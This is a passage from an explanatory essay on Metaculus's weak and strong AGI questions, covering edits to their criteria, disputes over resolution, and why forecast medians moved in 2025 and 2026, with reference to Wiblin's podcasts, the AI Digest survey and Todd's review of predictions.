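80,000 Hours calls the definition too strict, mainly because of the car. Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is about the opposite complaint, that the definition is too lenient. When Metaculus settles the strong question, the market's creator will decide whether it would be absurd to call the winning system AGI, based on whether anything fundamental would stop the system from, say, running a company or developing new medicines. Traders gave a 76% chance that the definition would prove too weak,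 though with very little play money at stake.

### Changes to the wording

Metaculus has changed at least two of the conditions. An early version of the weak question included a limit on SAT exams in the training data, but a copy from 2026 doesn't. People were still quoting the limit in forum arguments about Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, an essay series from June 2024, so Metaculus probably removed it after that, unless people were remembering the old text.

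The strong question no longer seems to require at least 75% on every MMLU subject. The copy of 26 February 2026 has only the 90% average, while Manifold's mirror of the question still has both requirements. Manifold launched around the end of 2021, so the change came between then and February 2026. In the 2026 copy, the link to the car's assembly guide leads to a page archived on 9 January 2025, so somebody edited the text on or after that day, though perhaps only to repair the link.

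Both changes make the definitions easier to satisfy. Dropping the SAT limit matters more, because it removed a condition that a capable model could fail for reasons unrelated to its mathematical ability. Neither change affects the Turing tests, the Atari game or the car, so they probably did not move the medians much.

### Whether to follow, amend or replace the text

Some forecasters want Metaculus to apply the text as written. Their best reason is that people who read the conditions and forecast accordingly shouldn't lose to people who went by a general feeling about AI. One trader on Manifold was betting against weak AGI by the end of 2025 specifically because of Montezuma's Revenge and the rule about a unified system. If "close enough" counted, reading the conditions that carefully wouldn't have helped. The drawback is that, whatever AI can do by then, the question can stay open because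 nobody has staged a Loebner-style final.

Others would go by the spirit of the text. The four tasks were a stand-in for generality in 2020, and the Operator essay argues that the weak question "seems resolved in spirit" since GPT-3 and Agent57. That is hard to defend for 2020, when the two abilities belonged to separate programs and GPT-3 couldn't have passed a Loebner final, but much easier for a 2026 model that writes proofs and finishes Portal. Going by the spirit also requires someone to judge whether it has been met. The creator of the Manifold market on weak AGI planned to go by the consensus of industry experts, and a commenter objected that this was like asking a car salesman how good the car is.

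Amending a question's text is a compromise. The SAT edit shows why it can help, because a condition that nobody can check adds only noise to the forecast. But forecasts made before an edit were for a slightly different question, and people who forecast years ago may never notice the change.

The last option is to start again with a better question. One question writer on Metaculus later called their own early definition of AGI out of date and wrote a new one around a long, informed and adversarial Turing test. A single test of this kind is hard to pass with narrow skill. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, one trader thought it unlikely that anything less than true AGI would pass. Another called the test pretty useless, because many humans would also fail if the examiners seriously suspected them of being machines. A new question also has no history, and much of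 the interest in the two old ones comes from their record since 2020.

If someone contests a claim that a system qualifies under the weak question, a three-person committee like the strong question's decides by majority vote, according to the text reproduced by Our World in Data (2023). The committee votes on whether the system satisfies the criteria as written, which favours the strict reading, but its members would still have to decide what counts as learning a game or as a test of the Loebner type.

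## Why the dates came closer and then receded

The known edits to the two questions made them easier to satisfy, so they can't explain why the median dates moved later between the spring and autumn of 2025. More plausible explanations are that some of the early dates forecasters had considered possible passed without AGI, that many people lowered their hopes for reasoning models, and that the group of forecasters setting the median may have changed. The passage of time alone is enough to explain the later date on the weak question. On the strong question, the optimism of early 2025 must also have faded, either because forecasters changed their minds or because others replaced them.

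### What waiting does to a median

Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance of arrival before September, and September comes with no arrival. The other 75% is now all there is, and the new median is the date that splits it in half. On the old curve, that date stood at 25% + 37.5% = 62.5%. In general, if a share x of the probability has expired, the new median is the date that used to stand at

x + (1 − x)/2 = 50% + x/2

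The forecaster gives a later date without having become any more pessimistic about AI.

In the copy of the weak question that probably dates from March 2025, Metaculus showed a 25% chance of arrival by 1 September 2025, 50% by 14 October 2026 and 75% by 8 May 2029. If the first date passes without arrival and nothing else changes, the new median is the old 62.5% point, which is halfway through the remaining probability. A straight line between the 50% and 75% dates puts that point at 25 January 2028. The actual median on 30 October 2025 was 17 October 2027, three months earlier, so the passage of time without arrival can account for the whole delay and a little more.

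This is a rough estimate, not a figure that Metaculus publishes, and it assumes that forecasters remove probability from dates that have passed. Many don't get round to it, so Metaculus added a button for refreshing old forecasts, which it announced in *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions*. The straight line probably also makes the estimate somewhat too late, because most forecasters' probability curves decline after the median. If the yearly chance of arrival, given no arrival so far, stayed constant between the median and the upper quartile, the estimate would be early November 2027.

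The estimate also assumes that all of the 25% expired. Some of it may not have, because a question can resolve to a past date. If forecasters kept half of it for that reason, the median would have moved only to June 2027, which is closer to the 19 April 2027 that Metaculus showed on 31 August. Alternatively, forecasters may have become more optimistic over the summer, which would have hidden part of the effect of waiting.

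The passage of time without an arrival could also explain why the median date for weakly general AI moved 216 days later between the end of August and mid-November, even if forecasters had not lost confidence. This would require the August forecast to have placed only about 9.5% of its probability within those eleven weeks, and it gave a 25% chance of arrival by 9 January 2026.

On the strong question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, however, waiting explains only ten to nineteen months of a 38-month move. On 22 February 2025 the median was 4 April 2030, and the quartiles were 10 October 2026 and 18 April 2038. If forecasters had spread the first 25% of their probability evenly over the time up to October 2026, about 10% would have expired by the end of October 2025. If they thought arrival more likely towards the end of that period, less would have expired, perhaps 5%.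 Waiting alone would then have moved the median to somewhere between January and November 2031, but it moved to June 2033. Waiting could have moved it that far only if about 20% had expired.

The result changes if the calculation starts from the forecasts of December 2024, before o3 had much effect on them.

| Question | Starting forecast | Probability expired | Median after waiting | Actual median, 30 Oct 2025 |
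|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 22 Dec 2024 | 25% | Mar 2029 | 17 Oct 2027 |
| Weak | Probably 2 Mar 2025 | 25% | Jan 2028 | 17 Oct 2027 |
| Strong | 22 Dec 2024 | 5–8% | Feb–Oct 2033 | Jun 2033 |
| Strong | 22 Feb 2025 | 5–10% | Jan–Nov 2031 | Jun 2033 |

Someone who kept the December forecast for strong AGI, ignored the events of 2025 and only ruled out each month that passed without it would have reached about the same date that Metaculus showed in October. In that sense, forecasters were no more pessimistic about strong AGI than before o3; they had lost the extra optimism of January and February. On the weak AGI question, they had become more optimistic by more than a year since December, even though the published date was later.

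Time passing without AGI can only move a median forecast later, so it doesn't explain why the dates came closer in early 2025. Forecasters must have learned something, or new people must have joined.

### Wiblin's explanation, and the parts he took back

In the podcast episode recorded on 29 January 2026, Wiblin attributes the early optimism to reasoning models, which could suddenly do many things that their predecessors had done badly. Company leaders encouraged this optimism. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected a "country of geniuses in a data centre" within two or three years.

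Much of the hope was that skills learned on problems with checkable answers, mainly mathematics and programming, would carry over to messier work. Training models to follow instructions had set a precedent by carrying over to almost everything users asked of them. But during 2025, new models became much better at mathematics and code and still could not book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened their timeline, because it closed off one route to very fast progress.

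Wiblin also argued that much of the jump in reasoning models' performance was a one-off. Relying on analyses by the philosopher Toby Ord, he attributed more than two thirds of the improvement to thinking for longer and the rest to reasoning better. Increasing thinking time from nothing to a minute per question was affordable, but increasing it to ten or a hundred minutes was too expensive for ordinary use because there weren't enough chips in the world.

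The training also took a lot of computing, and another thousandfold increase was out of reach. A model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning on a problem and then learn only whether the final answer was right, not which steps helped or hurt. Ord estimated that a model trained with this kind of reinforcement learning might learn a millionth as much from each unit of computing as it would with the older method of predicting the next word.

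These arguments fit the strong question better than the weak one. Three of the four weak conditions are a puzzle set, an exam and an Atari game, and a system can meet them mostly through progress on checkable tasks. The strong question also requires a robot that builds a model car from instructions, which takes the kind of skills that weren't spreading. That could be why the strong date moved further than the passage of time alone would explain, while the weak date didn't, though no forecaster's stated reasons are available to confirm it.

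GPT-5 probably affected Metaculus forecasts less than it affected newspaper coverage. Wiblin rejects a story he describes as popular among journalists and academics, that GPT-5 was a massive failure and proved that progress had more or less stopped. The timing also counts against GPT-5 as the reason the forecasts moved later. The strong median had probably reached 2033 in July, before the release on 7 August. The weak median was 2 May 2027 on 18 July, and the passage of time alone could have moved it as much as five months later by the end of August. Instead, it moved 13 days earlier. If anything, forecasters grew more optimistic about weak AGI in the weeks around the release, perhaps because of the Olympiad results.

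Even in January, Wiblin was not very sure of the explanation, because AI companies had repeatedly scaled up one ingredient until the returns fell, then found another. By July he was calling the January episode possibly "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded on 3 July, says the mood had turned while he was finishing the research for that episode. He attributes this mainly to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, which programmers found they could leave to do substantial projects alone. As far as he could tell, nobody had solved any of the supposed obstacles, such as the inability of models to keep learning on the job, and more data, computing power and reinforcement learning had made errors rare enough for such work.

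He also withdrew much of the argument about thinking time. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had analysed tasks set by the evaluator METR and found that an AI's cost stayed at around 3% of a human's as the tasks got longer. Models were writing far longer chains of reasoning mainly because people were giving them bigger jobs, which also take humans longer. This was one analysis of one benchmark, but it removed the reason for expecting AI to become too expensive to use within a few years.

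Wiblin now added that GPT-5 had been exactly on the existing trend. An Epoch AI index that combines about 40 benchmarks had been rising two to three times faster since September 2024 than before, with no pause in late 2025. This suggests that the pessimism of that autumn was a response to disappointed hopes more than to any slowdown. But the index doesn't measure what Metaculus forecasters believed at the time, and people can move their forecasts later for reasons that turn out to be wrong.

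Wiblin kept the point about messy work. In Stockholm, an AI manager from Andon Labs hired two baristas and arranged the electricity for a café, but it ordered 120 eggs though the kitchen had no way to cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Nobody outside the AI laboratories seems to know how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on this sort of work. Wiblin's own timeline shortened by about a year in the first half of 2026. He had called fully automated AI research plausible by 2029 or 2030, and now said 2028.

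### A different group of forecasters

Newcomers alone could also have moved the strong median. If nobody else updated, the 62 people who joined that question between 22 December 2024 and 22 February 2025 held about 56% of the weight on the latter date. By late October the number of forecasters had risen by some 300 to about 1,800, and under the same assumption everyone who had forecast by February together held about 2% of the weight. If the first newcomers were excited by o3 and the larger group that followed was calmer, the date could have come closer and then receded without anyone changing their forecast.

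Some of the original forecasters must have updated, so this is an extreme case. The best evidence against it comes from people who published forecasts under their own names. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) collects forecasters who gave a date at least twice, so changes in membership can't explain how each person's date moved. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates later during 2025, as did Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone in the collection who updated between January and April 2026 expected AGI sooner than before.

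The comparison is loose because the post treats somewhat different definitions of AGI as equivalent, rounds the forecasts to four dates, and includes some uncertainty ranges that are guesses. The people it covers also read one another, so their forecasts aren't independent. Still, their forecasts moved in the same direction as those on Metaculus in both years, so turnover alone is unlikely to explain the changes on Metaculus.

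On 18 June 2025, between the February and July readings, Metaculus also announced a change to its rules for automatically withdrawing old forecasts. This probably had little effect on these two questions, since the oldest forecasts already had almost no weight. A change in how people read the criteria is harder to rule out. Someone who first answers the general question "when will AGI arrive?" and later notices that the criteria include a model-car task will give a later date, and readers could not tell why from the published median.

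### What the AI Digest survey adds

The AI Digest survey, which was open when OpenAI announced o3, avoids several of these problems. Every question was about the state of things on 31 December 2025, so the deadline was fixed and the answers could be scored a year later.

Responses submitted after the announcement generally predicted faster progress, especially on FrontierMath, where o3's reported 24% had already beaten earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, which scored the survey with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the median FrontierMath forecast was roughly 10% before the announcement and roughly 50% after it. The eventual result was 40.7%, so the later respondents overreacted slightly but were much closer than if they had ignored the news.

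The two groups were different people, so part of the shift could reflect who took part after o3. AI Digest recruited its 421 respondents mainly through X and its newsletter. Nearly three quarters had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Such a group should have been more likely than most to overestimate AI progress in 2025.

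| Measure | Level given in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = strong expert solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
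| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Respondents were close on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Their largest error was on revenue, which was almost double the forecast. The $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that most respondents would still have forecast too low with a corrected one.

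Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third, made her forecasts on 13 December 2024, a week before o3 was announced. They were somewhat too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, and her revenue forecast of $17 billion was far too low. So for someone who already expected quick progress, o3 was mostly a surprise in mathematics. That is one reason not to assume that a big benchmark result should move an AGI date by years.

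Epoch AI compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The second group's forecasts of the research benchmarks scored slightly better, but the difference was well within chance. People can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Erdil expects AGI to take decades mainly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of how close it is.

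### Todd's review of the forecasts

In October 2026 Todd reviewed eighteen months of predictions and found that almost everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Those who overestimated it were mostly company leaders, and they did so only slightly. Events had moved at 70–90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, which many people had considered far too aggressive.

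The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

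Todd explains his own forecasting errors by saying that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older rate. He often forecast something halfway between, but the faster rate held. He made some of his formal forecasts in August 2025, when the strong median had already moved out to about 2033. If Metaculus forecasters were hedging in the same way, the late dates they gave that autumn allowed for a slowdown that did not happen.

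That suggests those dates were too late, but doesn't prove it. Todd's evidence is about benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, while the strong question also depends on a robot and a two-hour Turing test. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have little visible effect on GDP or employment by now.

The forecasters themselves have since returned to earlier dates. If the October 2025 crowd had learned nothing new, the same straight-line calculation would have moved the strong median from June 2033 to about September 2035 by December 2026. The 6 December copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised* shows 15 April 2030, more than five years earlier.
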